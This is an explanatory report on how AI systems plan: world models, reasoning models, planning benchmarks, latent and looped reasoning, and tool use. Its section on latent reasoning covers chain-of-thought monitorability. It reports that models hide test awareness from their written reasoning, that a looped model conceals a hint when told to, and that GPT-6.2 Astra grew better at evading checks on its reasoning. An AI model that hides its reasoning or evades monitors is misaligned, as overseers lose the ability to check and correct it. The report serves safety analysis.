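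The world model's predictions also have to stay accurate. In Go, MuZero kept playing better when it searched for up to 100 times longer than in training. In Atari games, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the world model was less accurate. Inaccurate predictions could be a bigger problem in an office, which is much harder to predict than an Atari game.

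### LeCun's six parts

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a much more general design in 2022. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from the observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need enormous numbers of examples and still drive less reliably. His explanation is that the teenager already has a world model, and can foresee a skid without having to cause one. His design has six parts, which a car approaching a junction can illustrate:

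- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensors, for example that another car is coming from the left.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from each possible action. The other driver may or may not stop, so it has to offer more than one prediction.
- The cost module turns each state into a single number for how bad it is. One part of it is fixed and covers immediate harm, such as damage to the car. The other part, the critic, learns to predict later costs.
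- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states with their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The configurator adjusts the other parts to the task, so that one world model could serve for both driving and cooking.

If W is the world model, C the cost, and s₀ the current state, the actor looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

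C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where each new state sₜ = W(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The system carries out only the first action, or the first few, before it observes the world and plans again. LeCun wants every part to be differentiable, so the system can calculate how a slight turn of the steering wheel would change the predicted cost. It can then improve a plan by small adjustments, whereas MuZero tests separate moves one by one.

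The world model would be a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the next scene instead of the picture. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that a driver has to anticipate how other cars will move, but not how the leaves on roadside trees will. Stacked JEPAs could plan at several levels, from the overall task of making crêpes down to the path of the cook's hand.

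Meta AI also admitted that the design did not specify how to build and train the configurator or exactly how to train the critic. Those are serious gaps, since the configurator is the part that would make the system general.

### The case against language models

LeCun thinks language models are useful but will not reach human-level intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* adds the complaints that language models predict likely words without knowing facts and keep no lasting memory of their experience. He accepts that they are getting very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

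In talks since 2023, he has also argued that errors accumulate over long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would succeed only 37% of the time.

That formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, which is much less true of reasoning models than of the models LeCun had in mind. Errors also compound in world models, because a prediction ten steps ahead rests on nine earlier predictions. The comparison with a child is a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't show that language models can't plan, and the leading ones already train on images as well as text. The complaint about memory is fair, but it applies to any system with fixed weights, including a JEPA.

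### What V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs have shown

The best evidence for LeCun's approach comes from work with a robot arm. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict an abstract description of hidden parts of each clip. They then trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of robot arm video so that the system could predict the effect of a movement.

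A user gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The system considers 800 random movements, predicts the outcome of each, and uses the network's abstract descriptions to measure how far each outcome is from the photograph. It then generates new candidates around the best ones, repeats this ten times, makes the resulting movement and observes the scene again. The table compares its success rates with those of Octo, a robot model that imitates demonstrations without planning. Each figure combines ten trials in each of two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the training videos.

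| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

A robot can't place a box it hasn't grasped, so the lower figure for grasping alone probably comes from a difference in how the trials were set up. The advantage over Octo is still large.

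V-JEPA 2's planning was shallow. In a comparison with another world model, it planned only one movement ahead, and that movement could be at most about 13 centimetres. To move an object, it also needed photographs of the intermediate stages, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so people had already done part of the planning by breaking the task into steps. The model took 16 seconds to choose each movement, and the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

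Assran and colleagues name accumulating errors as one obstacle to longer plans. Another is the number of possible plans. With ten candidate movements per step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop these ideas. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes chief executive Alexandre LeBrun as saying that the company starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. In March 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it had neither a product nor a research result of its own. In December 2025, LeCun and some of its engineers had published VL-JEPA, a small model that improved efficiency rather than planning: it reportedly matched similar-sized rivals at understanding images while doing far less work to produce text. ClawBeat's *World model companies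 are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September, quotes AMI's Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2, as saying that the company is in a "research and building phase".

LeBrun also predicted that every company would soon call itself a world-model company to raise money, and the term already covers very different things. World Labs uses it for Atlas (unrelated to the memory design of the same name), which generates images, 3D scenes and up to a minute of video. Such a system could help a robot plan, but generating a realistic scene is a different task from choosing what to do in it. The words "world model" in an announcement are therefore very weak evidence that a system can plan.

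### Planning that appears through training

Reasoning models do something like planning in their written working. To train one, a developer gives a language model problems with answers that software can check, such as mathematics questions, and has it attempt each problem several times. Training then makes the working in the correct attempts more likely. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it scored each attempt against the others in its group:

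advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If checking an intermediate result helps the model get the right answer, training rewards the checking along with everything else in that attempt, and the model checks more often without anyone having to tell it to. DeepSeek reported that an early version of R1 learned to re-examine its steps and try other approaches without any demonstrations.

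A classic puzzle with toy blocks shows why this helps. Block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A reasoning model might first write that it will put B on C, then notice that this traps A at the bottom and start again by moving C to the table.

In a reasoning model, the text it generates takes the place of MuZero's search tree, and the same weights propose a move, predict its result and judge it. This method is far more flexible because it works on any problem the model can describe, but it is also less dependable. The model may never consider a good alternative, or may lose track of the current state of the problem. MuZero avoids these failures because its formula makes it return to neglected moves and its software keeps an exact record of the tree.

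Language models can also look ahead without writing anything down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Activity corresponding to the words "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began that second line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

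The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Their intervention is stronger evidence of planning than a good poem would be, because changing the model's early activity changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. However, choosing a rhyme in advance is only part of planning. The experiment doesn't show that the model predicted a whole line for each candidate rhyme and picked the better one, and the lookahead was only one line. The model has no separate planning module, so inspecting its design for one would not have revealed this ability.

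### Results on planning puzzles

PlanBench, a set of tests from 2022, uses similar block puzzles to measure planning. Soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared it with ordinary language models. The paper also used disguised puzzles, which kept the same logic but replaced the usual words so that a model couldn't rely on familiar phrases.

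| Test | Best ordinary language model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 blocks, 2 to 16 steps | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same puzzles, disguised with other words | Under 5% | 52.8% |
| The same puzzles, disguised with random strings | About 0% | 37.3% |
| 6 to 20 blocks, at least 20 steps | Not reported | 23.6% |
| Impossible puzzles recognised as impossible | About 0% | 27% |

The drop on longer puzzles is too steep to be explained by small, independent errors at each step. Even if every easy puzzle had needed only two steps, a 97.8% success rate would imply about 98.9% accuracy per step, and so about 64% success on a 40-step plan. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited how much reasoning the preview version could write, which may partly explain the drop.

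Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the easy puzzles in about a quarter of a second each, whether or not they were disguised. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) got better results from o1 models by adding a separate program that checks each plan, which also ensures that the combined system never outputs an invalid one.

Newer models have surpassed these results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated to include models from 2026, tested language models without tools on 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle, some with hundreds of blocks. It compared the models with conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 international planning competition.

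| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5, for controlling lifts, had 1,729. This is hard to reconcile with the view that errors must ruin any long answer from a language model. The comparison with conventional planners isn't quite equal, because each planner had one processor core for up to 30 minutes, while the language models ran on far more hardware.

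The totals also combine puzzles that require different amounts of planning. In the block tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers. That procedure works for any number of blocks and requires almost no comparison of alternatives, so a model can produce a long valid plan by following it. Looking ahead matters more in Sokoban, because a player who pushes a box into a corner can't get it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. At least some of the models' success probably comes from knowing good procedures rather than planning in the strict sense.

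The strongest models score further below the maximum on *MindTopo* (2026), a more recent set of spatial puzzles. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on the reasoning tasks and 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy planning tasks, it scored 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%. Every model did worse at planning than at reasoning overall, but Astra did better at planning on the easy tasks, so its lower planning average comes from the harder ones. Difficulty picturing the space could contribute to the low planning scores as much as difficulty with planning itself.

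### A separate module or the behaviour alone

These results support the experts who expected planning to emerge from training, at least for puzzles with clear rules. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the very large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for reasoning. Observers could have anticipated this improvement only by watching how developers trained their models, since no new component appeared.

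Adding an external planner to a language model has had mixed results. *DisasterBench* (2026) tested 14 models with five planning methods on choosing sequences of software tools. One method, RAP, uses the language model as its own world model and searches a tree of its predictions, much as MuZero does. GPT-5.4 got its best result with RAP, 65.7%, but the small Ministral-3B scored only 3.9%. Several small models did worse with RAP than with a simpler approach. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. A search can only compare the outcomes the model predicts, so it adds little when the model predicts badly. This fits the difference between MuZero's results in Go and Atari.

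To test whether a system plans, an observer can give it longer tasks with the same rules. If the system compares outcomes, extra computing time should help it with these tasks, as it helped MuZero in Go. A score that stays flat however long the system works suggests that it is following a procedure or that its predictions have become unreliable.

Disguising the problems with new names is also useful, but may not be enough. Gemini's written working showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, even with random names. In the four kinds it never recognised, it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with normal names, which is fairly good evidence that it wasn't just recalling familiar puzzles. A stricter test would change the rules, perhaps with a version of Sokoban in which the player can pull boxes as well as push them. A system that predicts consequences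 should find the easier solutions that pulling allows, which a memorised procedure would miss.

Testers can also change the environment halfway through a task, for example by removing a block after the tenth move, and then compare the system with a fresh copy that starts from the altered position. A system still following its original plan would do much worse than the copy. MuZero and V-JEPA 2 should cope well with a missing block because they plan again after every action. If the rules themselves changed, MuZero's world model would keep predicting by the old ones until somebody retrained it, whereas a language model could read a description of the change.

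None of these tests can show whether a good planner has a separate planning module. To find out, researchers have to switch the suspected module off. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search in Atari to a single simulation per move, it still played well, apparently because its networks had already learned most of what the search provided. A company that announced a new planning module would need to show that switching it off makes the system much worse at unfamiliar tasks that it has to break into steps by itself.

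## Reasoning in internal states instead of text

Some reasoning already happens inside language models without appearing as text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. A standard transformer can do only a limited amount of this reasoning before it has to output text, and latent reasoning designs raise that limit.

### How far a model gets before it has to write

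Each token enters a transformer's first layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer changes the vector a little, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of processing per token, whether the next word is "the" or the answer to a difficult sum.

Later tokens can reuse some of this work, because each layer looks up the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens. But when the model processes the next token, a result that first appeared in layer 60 can influence only the layers above it, not layer 5. Only the chosen token goes from the top of the network back to the bottom. If a problem needs 200 steps in strict sequence, an 80-layer model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as reasoning models do.

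A token can carry much less information than a model's internal state. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The internal state vector in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 numbers, and at 16 bits each it could hold 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. Both figures are upper limits on the information the model actually uses, since a predictable token conveys far less than 16.6 bits and much of the vector may be redundant or noise.

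The comparison also leaves out the stored keys and values, which take up about 2.6 million bits per token in the same model. Transformers can look up so much of their earlier processing that some sceptics conclude they have no real bottleneck. This answers the concern about capacity but not the one about sequential processing, because an intermediate result can still return to the first layer only as a token.

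### Feeding a vector back in

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the last layer's vector straight back into the first layer as the next input, instead of using it to choose a word. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to text and writes its answer.

The Coconut experiments used GPT-2. In the hardest logic task, the model was given many interconnected statements, such as "every wumpus is a lempus", and had to decide which of two categories something belonged to. Most chains of statements didn't lead to the answer.

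| Task | Answer only | Written working | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Simple logic | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Logic with many dead ends | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

When a model reasons in text, it commits to one chain as soon as it names the next category. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, and Hao and colleagues found that the model used this to explore branches in parallel. Coconut did clearly worse than written reasoning in mathematics, where there is less need to search.

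*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on models with up to 4 billion weights, which are still far smaller than the leading systems. It also studied CODI, a related method in which a student model learns to match the internal numbers of a teacher that writes out its working.

### Repeating layers

Another approach sends the vector back to an earlier layer before the model chooses a token. If some layers run once and others run several times, then

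depth = layers that run once + (repeats × layers in the loop)

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer transformer that runs its middle two layers three times. This increases its depth to 2 + (3 × 2) = 8 without adding any weights.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes Huginn, a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion weights. It has two layers at the start, two at the end, and a block of four in between that can be repeated as often as the user likes. With 32 repeats, the model is 132 layers deep. More repeats greatly improved its results on reasoning tasks such as school mathematics, but required up to as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. The paper calls the model a "proof-of-concept", which seems fair. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested it on mathematics problems in *On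 the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* and found that it rarely used hints and didn't follow instructions reliably.

Looped language models such as ByteDance's Ouro usually repeat all their layers. One version of Ouro has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Both normally run through their layers four times, for depths of 96 and 192 layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that, after training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the Ouro models matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights on a wide range of tests.

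Ouro mostly saves memory, because running its 2.6 billion weights four times takes roughly as much calculation as running 10 billion once. Its developers also found that looping helped the model use its knowledge better but not store more of it.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing a four-layer block repeated up to 12 times with ordinary models of the same depth. On basic reasoning tasks, adding depth by repetition raised accuracy 1.19 times as fast as adding new layers. Astral Codex Ten expects new layers to be worth far more overall because they give a model room for more knowledge and more ways of thinking. It estimates that doubling the real layers is worth about 0.25 of a model generation, compared with 0.03 for doubling them by looping, but these figures are an AI model's guesses. Both views can be right if looping mainly helps a model apply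 what it already knows.

Extra loops don't help indefinitely. When Wang and colleagues ran Ouro with six and eight loops instead of its usual four, its accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks.

Some latent reasoners do not use language at all. *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* (Piacente, 2026) describes BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million weights from the company Pathway. It solved 29.5% of 400 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each, for about 0.07 cents per puzzle. It did well mainly on puzzles with fairly simple visual changes, so the result is better evidence of low cost than of general reasoning.

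### Why recurrence is hard to train

An ordinary transformer can be trained to predict every word of a 1,000-word passage at the same time, because all the words are already known. With Coconut's method, each vector depends on the one before, so a thousand vectors would need a thousand passes in a row. That wastes chips designed to do many calculations at once.

The model also has no examples of good internal vectors to copy, whereas the internet contains plenty of written reasoning. Hao and colleagues dealt with this by starting with written reasoning and replacing a little more of it with vectors at each stage of training. When they skipped the gradual stages, the model scored 14.4% on school mathematics, slightly below a model that answered immediately.

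Looping layers within a token avoids most of the first problem because all the tokens can go through the first loop together, then the second. But repetition can make the model's internal values unstable. A value that grows by 10% per loop is about 117 times as large after 50 loops, and one that shrinks by 10% per loop falls to about half a per cent of its original size.

Huginn's first two training runs failed. In one, the vectors for different words became almost identical, and in the other the model learned to ignore the results of earlier loops. Ouro's developers started with eight loops and cut them to four when training became unstable. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tackles the problem with a gate that at first leaves the vector almost unchanged and a limit on how much each layer can add to it.

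Ouro also has to learn when to stop. A small component, the halting gate, estimates a probability p(t) that the model should stop after loop t. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives the quantity that the first stage of training tries to reduce:

Σₜ p(t) × L(t) − β × H(p)

L(t) is the model's prediction error after loop t, so the first term is the average error over the possible stopping points. H(p) is larger when the probabilities are spread out, and β sets how much that counts. Without this second term, the gate might settle on one number of loops before it had learned how well the others work. In the second stage, the developers freeze the rest of the model and train the gate on how much each further loop reduces the error. If the error after successive loops were 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5, the gate should learn to stop after the third.

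### The breakthrough in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives latent reasoning a decisive role. In the scenario, a leading company adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its models in March 2027. Neuralese here means reasoning in vectors. Together with a better way of learning from solved tasks, this produces an AI that programs better than any person, and progress then speeds up sharply.

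*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces an explanation that compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. Such a person could do mathematics, but slowly and painfully. A model that could pass vectors from each token to the next would no longer have to reduce its reasoning to words. A 100-layer model that did this for 1,000 tokens could carry out 100,000 layers of processing in sequence.

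This is a reasonable argument for a jump, but it leaves out some advantages of text. A written "7" stays a 7, while small errors in a vector could build up from step to step. A model can also save text to a file or pass it to another program.

The authors guessed that companies had not adopted the idea because its benefits didn't yet outweigh its drawbacks, especially the loss of parallel training. They expected this to change by about April 2027, as training methods improved and more of the training moved to post-training, where a model already produces its tokens one at a time. If the drawbacks remained large, they expected adoption to come later. They also thought models might instead reason in a compact artificial language still made of tokens. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by contrast, predicts that language models will still reason in ordinary text that year.

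### Whether a leading model already does this

GPT-6 Astra is the most likely case of a model reasoning in internal states instead of text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance while making it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises the account of an anonymous source, who said the technique was recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

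Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping, and that Pachocki promised more details later. A week later, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka still treated the design as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), and Wang and colleagues describe it as speculation. The report about this leading model is credible and OpenAI has partly responded to it, but there is no published design that outsiders can check.

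Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out in September that Astra doesn't have what the scenario described, even if the report is right. A loop that ends before each token works much like a taller stack of ordinary layers. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, then going by Pachocki's statement, Astra could have a depth of up to 240 before it had to output a token. Alexander says that nobody can yet train a model to loop without limit, because models learn to reason largely from human writing. Hashim recounts that Kokotajlo reacted to the first report with much more alarm.

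*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that captures the difference. It is roughly the length of a system's longest chain of calculation that doesn't pass through readable text or similar material. In models with public weights, it has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. Designs that pass vectors from token to token could increase it enormously. An announcement of that kind of recurrence would be a much stronger architectural sign than one of a few loops. Such recurrence would also make human oversight harder, because people can check written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but can't yet read vectors reliably.

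How much the loops contributed, if Astra has them, can't be determined from its scores. Raschka found the model exceptionally good, but notes that it isn't ahead "by leaps and bounds" on an independent index of coding tasks. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model without loops.

### Why vaguer written reasoning is weak evidence

To an outsider, shorter or less informative written reasoning is an ambiguous sign of latent reasoning. OpenAI reported such a decline in Astra. Wang and colleagues point out that a more capable model may make fewer mistakes, and so have fewer corrections to write down.

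Their own experiments give the looping explanation only partial support. They gave models a hint and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned its use. When they told the smaller Ouro model to conceal the hint, its openness score on logic problems fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. On several other tasks, extra loops made little difference. Looped models were not consistently less open than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

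Before Astra, written reasoning was also a poor record of what models were doing. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini using words such as "marinade" and "watchers" in ways that were hard to interpret. It also reports that Anthropic translated some of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity into text and found signs that the model recognised it was being tested. These signs appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but the model hardly ever mentioned the possibility in its written reasoning.

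Training can have the same effect. If developers reward short answers, a model may learn to write compressed notes that nobody else can follow, even though its design is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude such changes from their measure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on two later models, says that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra got better at evading checks on its written reasoning. That result doesn't show whether the new model has more loops than the old one.

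A more direct test is to prevent a model from writing out its reasoning and measure how many dependent steps it can still complete. Wang and colleagues cite results showing that Astra can solve complex problems under this restriction. A large improvement would suggest that the model can do more between one word and the next, but additional ordinary layers or better training of the existing ones could produce it as easily as a loop.

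## Tool use and the software around the model

A language model that writes out its reasoning can also write a request for another program to do part of the work. Nearly every leading system now does this, so this sign, unlike latent reasoning, has a history that observers can check.

### One tool-use cycle

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a calendar, a translation program, Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. One of their examples is a sentence about a test that 400 of 1,400 participants passed. The model completes it as follows:

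1. The model reaches the point where the percentage belongs and writes a call, Calculator(400 / 1400), followed by a marker that means it expects a result.
2. The harness recognises the marker, stops the model and passes the sum to the calculator.
3. The calculator returns 0.29, and the harness inserts this into the text after the call.
4. The model continues from the longer text and writes "29%".

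The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. In current products, the harness usually begins by listing the available tools in the context window. The model then writes a tool call, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the window. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. If the model writes 400 / 14000 when it needs 14000 / 400, the calculator still returns an exact result, but not the one the model needs. Error messages also enter the window, which gives the model a chance to correct its next call.

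### From worked examples to reinforcement learning

Schick and colleagues had the model produce most of its own training material. It inserted possible calls into ordinary web text, the researchers ran them, and a filter kept those that made the following words easier to predict:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction error when it has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. A call's score is L⁻ minus L⁺, and the filter keeps the call only if the score is at least τ. A call that looked up the length of the Nile, placed just before the text stated it, scored 2.08. A call that divided 85 by 23 in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)" scored −0.02, so the filter rejected it. The method was wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. It also produced no examples of one tool's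 output feeding into another, so the model could not learn to chain tools.

A few months earlier, *ReAct* (2022) had combined reasoning and tool use mainly through prompting. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which a person had typed their thoughts between actions, and the model continued the pattern. It might write that a mug is probably in the kitchen, output the action to go there, receive the result from the harness and then write its next thought.

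The reason for ReAct's success is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, came from the close similarity between the examples and the task, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could lower it. On this evidence, it would have been a mistake to treat the alternating pattern itself as the advance.

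ReAct's developers expected better results from combining it with reinforcement learning. AI developers now combine the two, using the kind of training that produces reasoning models, but on tasks with working tools. This gives the model practice at chaining calls and recovering from failed ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, early agents were fragile because a badly formatted call or a missed result could ruin a whole task.

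### Memory, actions and decisions

"Tool use" covers systems that have little else in common. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed CoALA, a scheme for comparing them, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. They adapted it from older AI programs such as Soar, which stored rules like "if the room is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn it on" and applied whichever best fitted the situation.

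CoALA divides an agent's memory into working memory, which holds what the agent needs for the current decision, and three long-term stores. Episodic memory records past events, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds know-how in the model's weights and the agent's code.

External actions affect a website, a robot or a person. Internal actions affect only the agent. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning updates working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. A decision procedure proposes actions, sometimes compares them, and carries one out, then repeats the cycle.

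| Agent | Long-term memory it can add to | Actions | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, a kitchen robot | None | 551 fixed physical skills | Scores the skills and takes the best |
| ReAct | None | Reasoning, digital tools | Proposes one action and takes it |
| Voyager, a Minecraft player | A library of its own code | Reasoning, retrieval, learning, play | Proposes one piece of code and runs it |
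| Tree of Thoughts, a puzzle solver | None | Reasoning, submitting an answer | Proposes several ideas, compares them and can backtrack |

The scheme also defines where an agent ends and its environment begins. Wikipedia is outside the agent because other people can change it, but a private copy that only the agent can edit counts as memory. Parts that cannot work without each other belong to one agent.

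### Why tools might bring a jump

The simplest reason to give a model tools is exact computation. Schick and colleagues tested their trained model with its tools switched on and off. The weights were identical, so the comparison is unusually clean. They started from GPT-J, and GPT-3 is about 25 times larger.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
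| Arithmetic problems (ASDiv) | 7.5% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 5.2% | 6.3% | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| Questions about dates | 3.9% | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 43.9% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

Giving the model a calculator and a calendar, which did exactly what it could not, raised its scores several-fold. Wikipedia search helped much less with general knowledge. The search engine was crude, and the model could not rephrase a query that had failed.

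Tools also let a system find things out by acting. For example, a model can settle many doubts about whether its program works by running it instead of reasoning about it at length. Some of the experts Cremer interviewed thought that a system had to learn by intervening in a complex environment, and tool use makes that possible without a robot.

The strongest argument for a jump comes from systems that make their own tools. Voyager wrote small programs for tasks in Minecraft, kept the ones that worked and called them from later programs, so its program for fighting zombies could call its program for making a sword. It explored more of the game than versions without this library of saved programs.

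ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more elaborate case. Astra had somewhere to run code, and it built a set of tools for each unfamiliar game it played. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened. Such programs can do work that would be impractical in text. Writing out 100,000 possible plans at 20 tokens each would fill a two-million-token context window, but a short program can check them almost instantly.

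### Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling"

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a forecast on this kind of improvement. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that obvious handicaps kept models from using abilities they already had, like a person who has to do mathematics without a calculator or scratch paper. He expected that removing the handicaps, which he called "unhobbling", would bring "step-changes" in usefulness on top of the steady gains from larger training runs.

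His evidence included SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. GPT-4 solved about 2% of them alone and 14% to 23% inside Devin, a programming agent. On tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, systems built on GPT-4 improved from 5% to nearly 40%. The rise from 5% to 20% came from post-training, and the rest came from further post-training combined with tools and a better harness, so tools account for only part of the improvement.

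Aschenbrenner listed the remaining handicaps as no long-term memory, very limited computer use, little thinking before answering, an inability to work alone for days, and no knowledge of the user's company. He expected fixes to produce something like a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. He also predicted an economic "sonic boom", in which much of the value might arrive at once, because companies would need a lot of tedious work to fit intermediate systems into their business but very little to add a drop-in worker. He allowed that the fixes might fall short and leave the world with "expert chatbots".

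Aschenbrenner was right about where developers would put their effort. Reasoning models think before they answer, and leading systems can operate a computer, but the results are still uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. The second gain looks more like a step-change, although Astra's score is still under half the maximum. Aschenbrenner's forecast about workers remains open because its deadline is more than a year away.

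### Whether the tool or the model has the ability

One objection to unhobbling is that a tool may supply an ability the model still lacks. Toolformer's arithmetic score fell from 40.4% to 14.8% when the researchers switched its tools off, so most of the improvement depended on the calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same objection to retrieval used in place of memory.

The objection is right about what the weights contain, but tools don't simply substitute for what a model lacks. Schick and colleagues also trained smaller models, and those with fewer than about 775 million weights did roughly as well with tools as without them, although Wikipedia search helped somewhat. A calculator is useless to a model that can't tell which numbers to divide. Training on tool calls also seems to have taught the larger model some arithmetic, since it beat the original GPT-J even with the tools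 off.

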